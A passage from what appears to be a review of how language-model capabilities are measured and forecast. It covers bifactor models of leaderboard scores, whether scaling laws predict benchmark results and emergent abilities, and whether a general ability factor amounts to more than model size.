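If benchmark scores are regressed directly on log N, the slope depends both on how fast the underlying ability grows with size and on how well the benchmark measures it. Suppose that a score is λ times an ability plus a random error, and that the ability rises by β for each tenfold increase in parameters. The score then rises by λβ. With standardised scores and abilities, λ² is the share of the score's variance that comes from ability. If β is 0.6, a benchmark with 19% error variance has λ = 0.9 and a slope of 0.54,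 while one with 75% error variance has λ = 0.5 and a slope of 0.30. Both benchmarks test the same ability, so the smaller slope reflects more noise rather than a smaller benefit from size.

Errors in the recorded size flatten the slope on average, which statisticians call attenuation. Purely random errors in scores measured in percentage points make the slope less certain but don't flatten it on average.

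A raw slope also mixes general and specific ability. If a benchmark has a loading of 0.7 on g and 0.5 on its specific ability, its slope is 0.7 times the β for g plus 0.5 times the β for the specific ability. The slope can therefore be steep even if the specific ability doesn't depend on size.

### One steep slope and several flat ones

The table gives the slopes, the reliability of each slope, and how reliably a small sample of questions measures the ability. The last column comes from the bifactor model without size.

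| Ability | Slope per tenfold increase in parameters | Reliability of the slope | Reliability of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

On a question with a discrimination of 1 on general ability, a slope of 1.05 raises a 50% chance of success to 74%. If the question comes from MMLU-Pro and also has a discrimination of 1 on the ability specific to that benchmark, the chance rises to 83%. Hardy and colleagues take the extra slope as evidence that larger models gain knowledge beyond their general improvement. This is plausible because the benchmark covers many academic subjects, but the slope varied considerably between samples of questions.

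The other specific slopes are close to zero. Hardy and colleagues describe the one for MuSR as slightly negative, but their table gives 0.04, and with a reliability of 0.07 the sign means little. These slopes are consistent with larger models reasoning better, because larger models do score higher on GPQA and BBH through general ability, g. Only the part of those scores unrelated to g does not rise with model size. The questions in GPQA, BBH and MuSR measure that part poorly, so their near-zero slopes are weaker evidence than the slopes for IFEval and MATH.

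Post-training had a much larger effect on instruction following than size did. Models with a chat template, a sign of instruction tuning, were 1.82 units higher on the IFEval ability but 1.03 units lower on the MuSR ability. Hardy and colleagues suggest a trade-off between following instructions and flexible reasoning. Testing this would require a controlled experiment, because these are correlations among models that people chose to submit, and the MuSR effect was much less stable than the IFEval effect.

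For comparison, they also fitted a regression to the raw scores that let the effect of size vary by benchmark, contributor, architecture and type of model. The slope for size had a reliability of 0.53. Reliability here is β²/(β² + v), where β is the average slope and v is the variance of the slope across those settings, so the slope's standard deviation was 94% of its average. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one setting in seven has a negative slope.

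The reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.97 measure different things, so the increase is not simply the benefit of removing measurement error. The first depends on how much the slope varies across benchmarks, contributors and other settings, while the second, as Hardy and colleagues calculated it, depends on how much the general slope varies between samples of questions. Differences between benchmarks account for 30% of the instability in the raw slope, and the bifactor model uses separate slopes for those differences. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two reliabilities are not directly exchangeable, although their abstract contrasts them.

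### A different top of the leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by estimated general ability instead of average score. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one of the about 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, while 64% of those at the bottom stayed there. They conclude that the top positions are very sensitive to noise.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain so much change. If both rankings came from bell-shaped scores with a correlation of about 0.86 throughout, nearly half of the top 1% would have stayed there. The leading entries therefore probably differ from the rest in some systematic way. Their contributors may have tuned them for the leaderboard's benchmarks, which would raise the average score through specific abilities such as instruction following. The ranking by g excludes those abilities by design, but some users would want them to count.

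The latent regression may also have shifted some models' estimates. It pulls an uncertain estimate towards the value expected from a model's size, type and contributor, so a small model with exceptional scores loses some of its lead. This is useful for estimating slopes but questionable for ranking individual models. After the regression, g followed size more closely than before, which isn't surprising because size had helped to estimate it.

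### Dependence that no structure removed

All these models assume local independence, which means that once the abilities are known, a correct answer to one question doesn't help predict the answer to another. To check this, Hardy and colleagues tested, for each pair of questions, whether the fit would improve if the two questions' errors could correlate. They then looked for patterns across the random samples.

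All six structures left correlations between questions unexplained, and all underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks were related. The correlations also didn't closely match the grouping of questions into benchmarks. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the bifactor model's comparative fit index (CFI) fell only from 0.84 to 0.80.

An unmeasured trait could produce such correlations. Suppose models differ in how well they follow a required answer format, that this trait has a variance of 1, and that it affects two questions with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. If the measurement model omits the trait, the errors on those questions will have a covariance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, even if one question is about chemistry and the other about grammar. Shared base models are another likely cause. The contributor effects only partly account for shared base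 models, because many different people fine-tune the same Llama or Qwen model.

Leftover dependence between questions makes ability estimates look more precise than they are. If the errors on 50 questions have an average correlation of 0.05, the questions provide about as much information as 14 independent ones (50/(1 + 49 × 0.05)). This could also affect the short adaptive tests of Truong and colleagues, whose model also assumes independent errors. Dependence can also inflate the general factor, g. In human data, bifactor models are known to absorb such correlations into g, and Hardy and colleagues say nobody has yet studied whether the same happens with language models.

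## Whether scale predicts scores reliably enough to build on

The slopes that Hardy and colleagues estimated describe language models that already existed. A measurement model that includes scale should also predict what larger language models will be able to do, which requires the relation between scale and scores to stay the same as models grow. For loss, this relation has held over many orders of magnitude. It is less certain for benchmark scores, because some have jumped unexpectedly and others follow no simple curve.

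### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the small models' scores would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until 68 billion parameters, at 10^23 FLOP.

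Extrapolating from the flat scores of earlier models would have given the wrong prediction for larger ones on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla also failed the test. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later scored above chance without any such change.

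These thresholds no longer hold. Wei and colleagues warned at the time that better data or training could lower them, and Llama 2 7B later scored 44% on MMLU with about a quarter of the compute at which GPT-3 had first clearly beaten guessing.

### How smooth progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent emergent abilities to the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p^L. Tokens aren't independent, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones.

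Take an answer of ten tokens, and suppose that the loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Relative compute | Loss per token | Chance that one token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
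| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

On a test of 500 questions, the first two models would probably get nothing right. The third would get about 9 right, the fourth 68 and the fifth 184. Each model is better than the one before, but the scores make the ability seem to appear suddenly. The last column is e^(−10 × loss), so its negative logarithm falls as a power of compute, which is the form of Krajewski and colleagues' direct law. The rise is therefore predictable once a few models score measurably above zero.

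Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the models improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got some answers exactly right. On BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks and 39 preferred metrics, over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified appeared under two metrics, exact match and the right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to the options.

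Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. They found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, loss improved even among models whose scores were flat. But they noted that this improvement did not predict where the scores would start to rise, and that problem remains. People who use a model for arithmetic want correct sums, and an answer of 9,812 instead of 4,812 is off by 5,000 even though only one digit is wrong. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, the count of wrong tokens correlated poorly with exact match, so a good forecast of the smooth measure would not give a good forecast of the score.

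A smoother metric does not always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues scored models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese benchmark, by the Brier score and by the probability of the correct answer. Models started to improve on both measures, as they did on accuracy, only after their pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

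### Luck in training

Chance can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of random seeds. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model per size might therefore see a steady rise or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The two groups also appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, so right-or-wrong scoring can't fully explain the jumps.

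They found something similar in Qwen2.5 0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. All copies of the 1.5B model scored around chance or better.

If 30% of training runs score 80% and the rest score zero, the average is 24%, but no run scores near that. A scaling law could predict the average correctly and still be a poor guide for a developer who can afford only one large run. Nobody knows how common such splits between runs are in full-scale pretraining, because training hundreds of large models with different seeds would cost far too much.

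### The part played by wrong options

On a multiple-choice question, a model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability. The score therefore depends on the probabilities of the wrong options too, while the loss on the right answer does not. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is a major reason scores are harder to predict than loss.

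Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, with nearly all the rest going to text that isn't one of the options. A larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.08. The loss on the right answer falls from 3.9 to 2.8, a large improvement, but the chosen answer changes from right to wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how strongly the models' scores correlated with their compute. When the score was the log probability of the right answer, about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions had a correlation above 0.75. When they divided that probability by the total for all the options, the share dropped to about 40%, and it was lower still when they marked answers simply as right or wrong. The Brier score didn't help, because it also depends on the wrong options. The probabilities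 of right and wrong options tended to rise together with compute, but for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

They also argue that these fluctuations do not average out over a benchmark, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. This seems only partly right. If one question changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the changes cancel in the average. A systematic change would not cancel, for example if models above a certain size all began to prefer the same kind of plausible mistake. The mechanism therefore explains why single questions are unpredictable better than it explains why whole benchmarks would be. It does point to a weakness in the two-step method, whose second step converts the loss on the right answer into accuracy as if the wrong options didn't matter.

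### How many tasks follow a clean law

To find out how common irregular scaling is, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks in the study by Gadre and colleagues. They looked for a close fit to a simple law such as

score = a e^(cx) + b,

where x measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed such a law. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend or rose abruptly.

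The 39% figure depends on what counts as a clean law. Lourie and colleagues call S-shaped curves "breakthrough" scaling and count them as failures because they are hard to extrapolate. A logistic law has that shape, so it might fit some of the 28 failures.

Their examples of how the set-up can alter a trend also differ in importance. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama text collection did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on programming code instead, the C4 models looked better. The scores were the same in both comparisons and only the loss measure changed, so this is a problem for laws based on loss but not for laws based on compute.

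It is more troubling that three of the ten tasks shared by Gadre and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues behaved differently in the two projects, even for models trained on the same text. CommonsenseQA followed a clean scaling law in the Magnusson data but went up and down in the Gadre data, where the questions had fewer answer options. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise. BoolQ scores had no trend in the Magnusson data, but Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of losses among those models, which makes it another case of range restriction.

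Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Small-Scale Experiments*, that careless tuning accounts for some of the trouble with small models. They trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many combinations of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). With 4 combinations per size, they could see no scaling law for loss. With 64 they could see a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

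Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying four combinations at random therefore gives a 28% chance (1 − 0.921^4) of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. Small models will often look worse than they should, which makes the fitted curve too steep. However, these experiments measured loss and don't show that better tuning would make the 28 irregular tasks regular.

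### Why some forecasts succeed

Some predictions have nevertheless succeeded. Krajewski and colleagues' direct law had an average error of 2 points, OpenAI predicted most of GPT-4's HumanEval results from far smaller models, and Ruan and colleagues forecast several of Wei's emergent tasks from other benchmark scores. These successes and the failures above mostly come from studies of different things.

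Krajewski et al. and OpenAI each studied a single developer's series of models, while Lourie et al. compared models trained on different text. This difference matters because two models with the same loss can be expected to have the same abilities only if they were trained on the same data, a condition Lourie et al. rely on in their later work.

Prediction across many training recipes is harder but possible. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of compute. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, the boundary kept moving up. The test was lenient because it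 covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it involved no extrapolation to larger models. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the coverage error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. Among base models, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less.

The choice of tasks explains another part of the disagreement. Gadre and colleagues reported that loss predicts the average over many tasks well, while Lourie and colleagues found most individual tasks irregular in the same data. Both can be true because independent deviations partly cancel in an average. If each of 46 tasks deviates from its trend by 5 points, independently of the others, their average deviates by only 5/√46, or 0.7 points. OpenAI's choice of metric also helped, because the average logarithm of the pass rate has no sudden rise at the bottom as long as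 every problem has a measurable pass rate.

Finally, forecasts become less certain the further they reach from the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the effect of an error in a fitted exponent grows with the logarithmic distance from the data. The same is true of a logistic slope. Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79 for MMLU-Pro had a standard error of 0.19. For a prediction of 50%, an error of that size shifts the score by about 5 percentage points one tenfold step from the middle of the data, and by about 14 points three steps away. Both figures assume that the curve has the right shape.

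*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests whether the pass rate of Pythia 12B on one benchmark can be predicted from models in the same family trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when they included models with at least about a hundredth of Pythia 12B's compute, and unreliable when all the models fell below that level. OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation, made under favourable conditions, is an exception to this rule of thumb.

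### Forecasts that learn the curve

If no single formula fits all tasks, a program could learn the shapes of the score curves from past training runs. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a Transformer with 19.5 million parameters to do this. It predicts a range for a language model's score later in a training run from the model's scores so far, the compute between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. They trained it on 144 of the runs that Magnusson and colleagues had made public, with scores on 66 tasks.

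On new runs, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points of a logistic law that predicts score from loss. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law. The test runs included larger models and one that wasn't a pure Transformer. The network also did better on 13 tasks left out of its training than logistic laws fitted to those tasks. Its prediction ranges were well calibrated, since those meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

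Each method had an advantage in the comparison. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic law the true future loss, which nobody would have in practice, but they gave only the network the first 20% of the scores from the run being forecast. About 90% of the improvement came from combining this history with a learned predictor, and only 10% from the token probabilities. An existing program trained on general learning curves did only about as well as the logistic law, so history alone was not enough. The network helps a developer decide whether to continue a run after a fifth of the compute has been used. It doesn't predict scores for a model whose training hasn't begun. The tests covered only classification tasks.

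Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, keep simple formulas but replace loss and compute with a better predictor. They run a model on an expert's worked solution and record measures at each token, such as whether the expert's next token was among the model's top five predictions. Combining ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxy metrics. These metrics can separate models that all score near zero, because a model may predict the tokens of a solution fairly well long before it can produce one.

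On benchmarks left out of the fit, a combination of the metrics ranked 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. Patel and colleagues also fitted curves to early checkpoints of one model, OLMo 3 7B, and tested them on its final checkpoint, which had about 18 times as much training. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for compute.

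The proxies had the lowest error on only five of the ten benchmarks, so their advantage came largely from avoiding big misses, such as the 13-point error from using compute on CommonsenseQA. The test also appears to use the proxies' measured values at the final checkpoint. A real forecaster would have to predict those values too, though they followed smooth curves when Patel and colleagues extrapolated them over a fourfold increase in training. These results come from one model's training run, and Patel and colleagues leave open whether the curves hold across model sizes.

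*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with scores near zero in another way, by giving small models hints. If a hint adds 2 to the logit, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem gets a 7% chance, and on 200 problems the expected number of correct answers rises from 2 to 14. The researchers fit accuracy as a joint function of scale and the amount of help, then set the help to zero to forecast a large model's accuracy. This resembles item response theory, with the hint lowering the question's difficulty.

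### What this means for the four views

The direct view depends most on scale predicting scores reliably, because it needs a separate stable curve for every benchmark. The evidence supports such curves for one recipe, for scores clearly above chance and over one or two tenfold increases in compute, but not applying them to an arbitrary task or to another developer's models.

An analyst can estimate ability from scores alone without assuming any relation to scale, so irregular scaling doesn't directly undermine the estimates. But this approach assumes that scores rise with ability, and a single loading can't describe a benchmark whose scores rise and then fall as models improve. Without scale, the analyst also has to forecast future abilities from something else, usually the date.

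Using scores in place of compute avoids the differences between recipes, which is probably why Ruan and colleagues' formulas also worked on later models. But the curve from ability to the target score can still bend beyond the range of the weaker models.

Putting scale inside the measurement model requires less regularity than the direct view does. Only the abilities have to follow scale. They are estimated from many benchmarks at once, and prediction works best for such aggregates. An irregular benchmark can have a small loading and a large error. The risk is that the shared slope is wrong for a new family or for models far above the fitted range. This approach should also forecast better, but it has not yet done so, since a simple compute law with family intercepts beat the latent-variable framework.

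Forecasts registered before training could settle much of this disagreement. Before training, several developers would have to publish their planned parameters, tokens and compute, and agree on a set of tasks. The set should include some tasks on which current small models score near zero. Supporters of each view would then submit a range for every score at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute of the models used to fit their forecasts. Observational laws would need a separate category because they require scores from the finished model. OpenAI's advance forecast of GPT-4's scores covered only one training recipe and one benchmark.

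Such a test should have many recipes, even if that means fewer tasks, because forecast errors for the same model on different tasks tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, then 100 forecasts from 5 recipes and 20 tasks are equivalent to about 15 independent ones (100/(1 + 19 × 0.3)), while 100 forecasts from 20 recipes and 5 tasks are equivalent to about 45.

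## Whether the general factor is more than model size

If scale predicts benchmark scores well enough, a measurement model may not also need a general ability. Kearns argues that the general factor in earlier studies is a proxy for parameter count, and is revealed as an illusion when the statistical model includes that count. Hardy and colleagues also included size, but they kept the general factor and found that it rose steeply with size. They link about 40% of the variance in leaderboard scores to size, leaving about 60% unexplained by it.

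Part of the disagreement is about what it means to call the general factor a "proxy" for model size. The factor might be just another name for size, a real ability that depends only on size, or an ability that rises with size but also differs between models of the same size. In the second case, the factor would be like height in a school where all children grew at exactly the same rate. Height would correlate perfectly with age, but it would still determine who could reach the top shelf.

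### Two benchmarks at a fixed scale

Suppose that ability follows

ability = β log(scale) + u,

where u is unrelated to scale, and that two benchmark scores are λ₁ and λ₂ times the ability, plus unrelated errors. The covariance of the scores is then

λ₁λ₂(β² Var(log scale) + Var(u)).

Among models of the same scale, Var(log scale) is zero, so the covariance between the two benchmarks reduces to λ₁λ₂Var(u). If the benchmarks still correlate among these models, they share something other than scale.

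For example, suppose the loadings are 0.9 and 0.8, β is 0.8 per tenfold increase in scale, and log₁₀(scale) has a standard deviation of 0.75. Scale then contributes (0.8 × 0.75)² = 0.36 to the variance of ability. If Var(u) is 0.64, the total variance of ability is 1 and the covariance of the two scores is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the scores are standardised, this is also their correlation. At a fixed scale, the covariance falls to 0.72 × 0.64 = 0.46 and the variances fall to 0.71 and 0.77, so the correlation is 0.46/√(0.71 × 0.77), or 0.62.

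The table repeats the calculation for other divisions of the variance.

| Share of ability's variance due to scale | Correlation across all models | Correlation at a fixed scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 36% | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.72 | 0 |

The correlation across all models is the same in every row, so it doesn't indicate how much of the general factor is scale. The correlation at a fixed scale falls as scale accounts for more of the factor, but slowly at first. Scale can account for more than a third of the variance in ability and lower this correlation by only 0.10.

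A correlation of zero at a fixed scale would not show that the general factor is only another name for scale, because an ability that depended on scale alone would give the same result. To tell the two apart, someone would have to change the ability without changing the scale.

### What the BBH subtasks still share

Kearns began with the correlations between the 19 BBH subtasks, across 4,395 models. They averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11, between judging sentences about sports and working out who is lying, to 0.93, between two tasks about recalling the attributes of listed objects. (These are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models.)

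Kearns then fitted a logistic curve in log parameter count to each subtask and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell only to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue, which measures the variation along the strongest single dimension, fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. A test for the number of factors suggested five before this adjustment and six after.

If all subtasks had the same loading on one general ability, a fall from 0.64 to 0.48 would mean that size accounts for about 48% of the variance in that ability. This estimate is rough, but Kearns got a similar figure from a factor model of the raw scores that left out size, where a logistic curve in log parameter count explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac's correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and parameter count implies a smaller share. So the general factor in these data is not just parameter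 count.

The capabilities Kearns estimated also predicted withheld subtasks much better than parameter count did, so they almost certainly contain information besides model size.

Some of the remaining variation may still come from the amount of training text, which parameter count doesn't measure, so its effect is included in u. Scale as a whole could therefore account for more than the 48% that parameter count does.

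### Why the dominant factor shrank

The main evidence for calling the general factor an illusion is a drop in the largest factor's share of the variance that the factors explain together. In the ordinary factor model of raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of this variance and had the largest loadings on 15 of the 19 subtasks. In the structured capabilities model, which includes model size, the largest factor accounted for 41%.

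But Kearns made two changes between those models, adding size and converting the scores to a logit scale. A model with only the logit conversion separates their effects.

| Model | Largest three shares | R² of those factors with size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, without size | 72%, 16%, not given | 0.47, 0.42, not given |
| Logit scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Logit scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

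The largest share is 41% in both logit models, so adding model size changed almost nothing. The logit conversion seems to have broken up the dominant factor, possibly because it stretches differences near the guessing rate and near 100%, so that other models and subtasks now contribute most to the correlations.

Even the change from 72% to 41% doesn't show that a general factor has disappeared. The analyst can usually rotate the factors, replacing them with combinations that fit the data equally well, and this can change each factor's share of the explained variance. Suppose two subtasks have loadings of 0.8 and 0.8 on one factor, and 0.3 and −0.3 on a second, uncorrelated factor. The squared loadings sum to 1.28 for the first factor and 0.18 for the second, so the first accounts for 88% of the explained variance. After a 45-degree rotation, the loadings are 0.78 and 0.35 on one factor and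 0.35 and 0.78 on the other, and each factor accounts for half. The correlation between the subtasks is 0.55 both before and after the rotation. Kearns also let the factors correlate with one another, and a general factor can underlie several correlated factors.

The new factors still correlate with size, which is also unsurprising because the structured model makes each capability depend on size. Testing whether a general ability remains after accounting for size would require the correlations between the residuals of the five capabilities. Kearns instead reports the correlations between the residuals of the subtasks, which are still substantial.

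### What the fit indices test

Kearns's other argument is that the model with size is more parsimonious, meaning that it fits well for its complexity. The usual measures of this are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria,

AIC = 2d − 2 ln ℓ

BIC = d ln m − 2 ln ℓ,

where d is the number of constants the analyst estimates, m is the number of language models and ℓ is the highest likelihood the statistical model can reach. Lower values are better. For the logit scores, the results were as follows.

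| Index | Better when | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | Lower | 1,547 | 2,127 |
| CFI | Higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | Lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR | Lower | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC | Lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | Lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

Both models fit well by the usual standards. The model without size does slightly better on the first four indices, which measure how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations, but the model with size does much better on AIC and BIC. The pattern is similar for the raw scores.

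Including size improves the AIC by 3,295, although it adds only five constants. For 4,395 models, this is about the improvement to expect if the five capabilities together predicted 53% of the variance in log size (1 − e^(−3,305/4,395)). The better AIC and BIC are therefore very strong evidence that capabilities are related to size, but nobody in this dispute believes the two are unrelated, and Hardy and colleagues would expect the same result.

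Testing whether the general factor is only a proxy for model size requires a comparison with a model in which size completely determines capabilities, leaving no residuals. Kearns didn't fit such a model. It would probably fit badly, because the subtasks still correlate at 0.48 after adjusting for size.

Adding size to the model adds 19 relationships to fit, one between size and each subtask, but only five constants. If size affected the subtasks only through the five capabilities, the 14 extra constraints would raise χ² by about 14, but it rose by 580. Size apparently has some effects on particular subtasks that the capabilities don't capture, although the overall fit remains good and, with thousands of language models, even a small departure from this assumption gives a large χ².

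### Fine-tunes of the same base model

Correlation between benchmark scores at a fixed model size can also come from shared ancestry. Suppose that half the 7-billion-parameter models on a leaderboard are fine-tunes of one base model and half are fine-tunes of another, and that the first group scores 1 unit higher on average on each of two benchmarks. Within each group, the scores have a variance of 0.25 and are uncorrelated. The difference between the groups adds 0.25 to the variance of each score and 0.25 to their covariance, so the overall correlation is 0.25/0.50 = 0.5. That is slightly more than what remained in Kearns's data, and it comes from a single difference between two base models, however many fine-tunes there are.

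In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treated the base model as a common cause of all abilities. They identified the base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 models on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. This took some work because the base model listed there was often itself a fine-tune of another model.

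Across the whole leaderboard, three principal components explained 97% of the variance in the six benchmark scores, and the largest explained 76%. Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis on the fine-tunes of each of the eight most common base models. The three components spanned almost the same space for five of them (two Llama 3 models and three Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters), but fine-tunes of Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 0.5B varied in clearly different directions. Missing scores for fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 14B were also easier to fill in from other fine-tunes of that model than from the whole leaderboard. Using a single set of components for all models therefore hides some real differences between base models.

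Comparing fine-tunes of one base model holds size and pretraining compute fixed almost automatically, so any differences in their abilities have other causes.

Jin and colleagues studied how these abilities affect one another using a linear causal model, in which each ability is a weighted sum of the abilities before it plus an independent source. If the weight from reasoning to instruction following is 0.5, raising reasoning by 1 unit raises instruction following by 0.5 units, while improving instruction following leaves reasoning unchanged. Correlations within one group of fine-tunes can't establish which ability influences the other, so Jin and colleagues used groups from several base models. They assumed that the order of the abilities and the way abilities produce scores are the same across base models while the weights differ, and searched for the arrangement that best fit all the groups.

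They found three abilities in a chain, using fine-tunes of two Llama and two Qwen models. The first, which they call general reasoning, reflected BBH and MMLU-Pro. It influenced instruction following (measured mostly by IFEval), which influenced advanced mathematics. Their 2025 web summary of the study describes general reasoning as mostly fixed by pretraining. General reasoning also correlated more strongly with the base model's compute than the other abilities did.

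So the ability most like a general factor is also the one most closely tied to scale, which fits Kearns's view better than the BBH correlations do. But it was the least stable of the three abilities. Adding two smaller base models turned it into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the other two stayed the same. The causal directions also depend on assuming a linear chain with nearly independent sources, which leaderboard data can support but not prove.

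In one experiment, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on about 500 instruction examples from IFEval, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems improved noticeably. The researchers suspect that some improvements in mathematics scores after post-training come from better instruction-following rather than better mathematics. If so, benchmarks can correlate among models of the same size because they all require answers in the right form, which many people would hesitate to call general ability.

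### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers also differ in how much their training data resembles the tests. According to an abstract in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Social Foundations of Computation Members Publications*, one model family may seem better than another simply because it was trained more on the test task. This would inflate u for some families. If the extra training covered only some benchmarks, it would also create narrow factors that look like special abilities.

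Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, dealt with this by fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training examples before testing it. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples each. For each model and benchmark, they chose the best fine-tuned version using separate validation questions, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned models to test.

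The benchmarks' rankings of the models became much more similar. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on average, so two benchmarks ordered about 88% of pairs the same way instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions whose ranking had been unlike the others, τ rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

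The table of scores also came closer to having rank one, so multiplying one number for each model by one weight for each benchmark would reproduce it more accurately.

| Principal component | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 70% | 86% |
| Second | 13% | 7% |
| Third | 4% | 2% |
| Fourth | 3% | 1% |
| Fifth | 2% | 1% |

Among the 26 Qwen models, the largest component rose from 74% to 93%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one factor dominates a model's potential, and that the smaller components in ordinary scores may reflect what each model happened to see in training. This is good evidence against treating every component as a separate ability. But they had excluded six benchmarks for anomalies in fine-tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models, which may have made the remaining benchmarks agree more.

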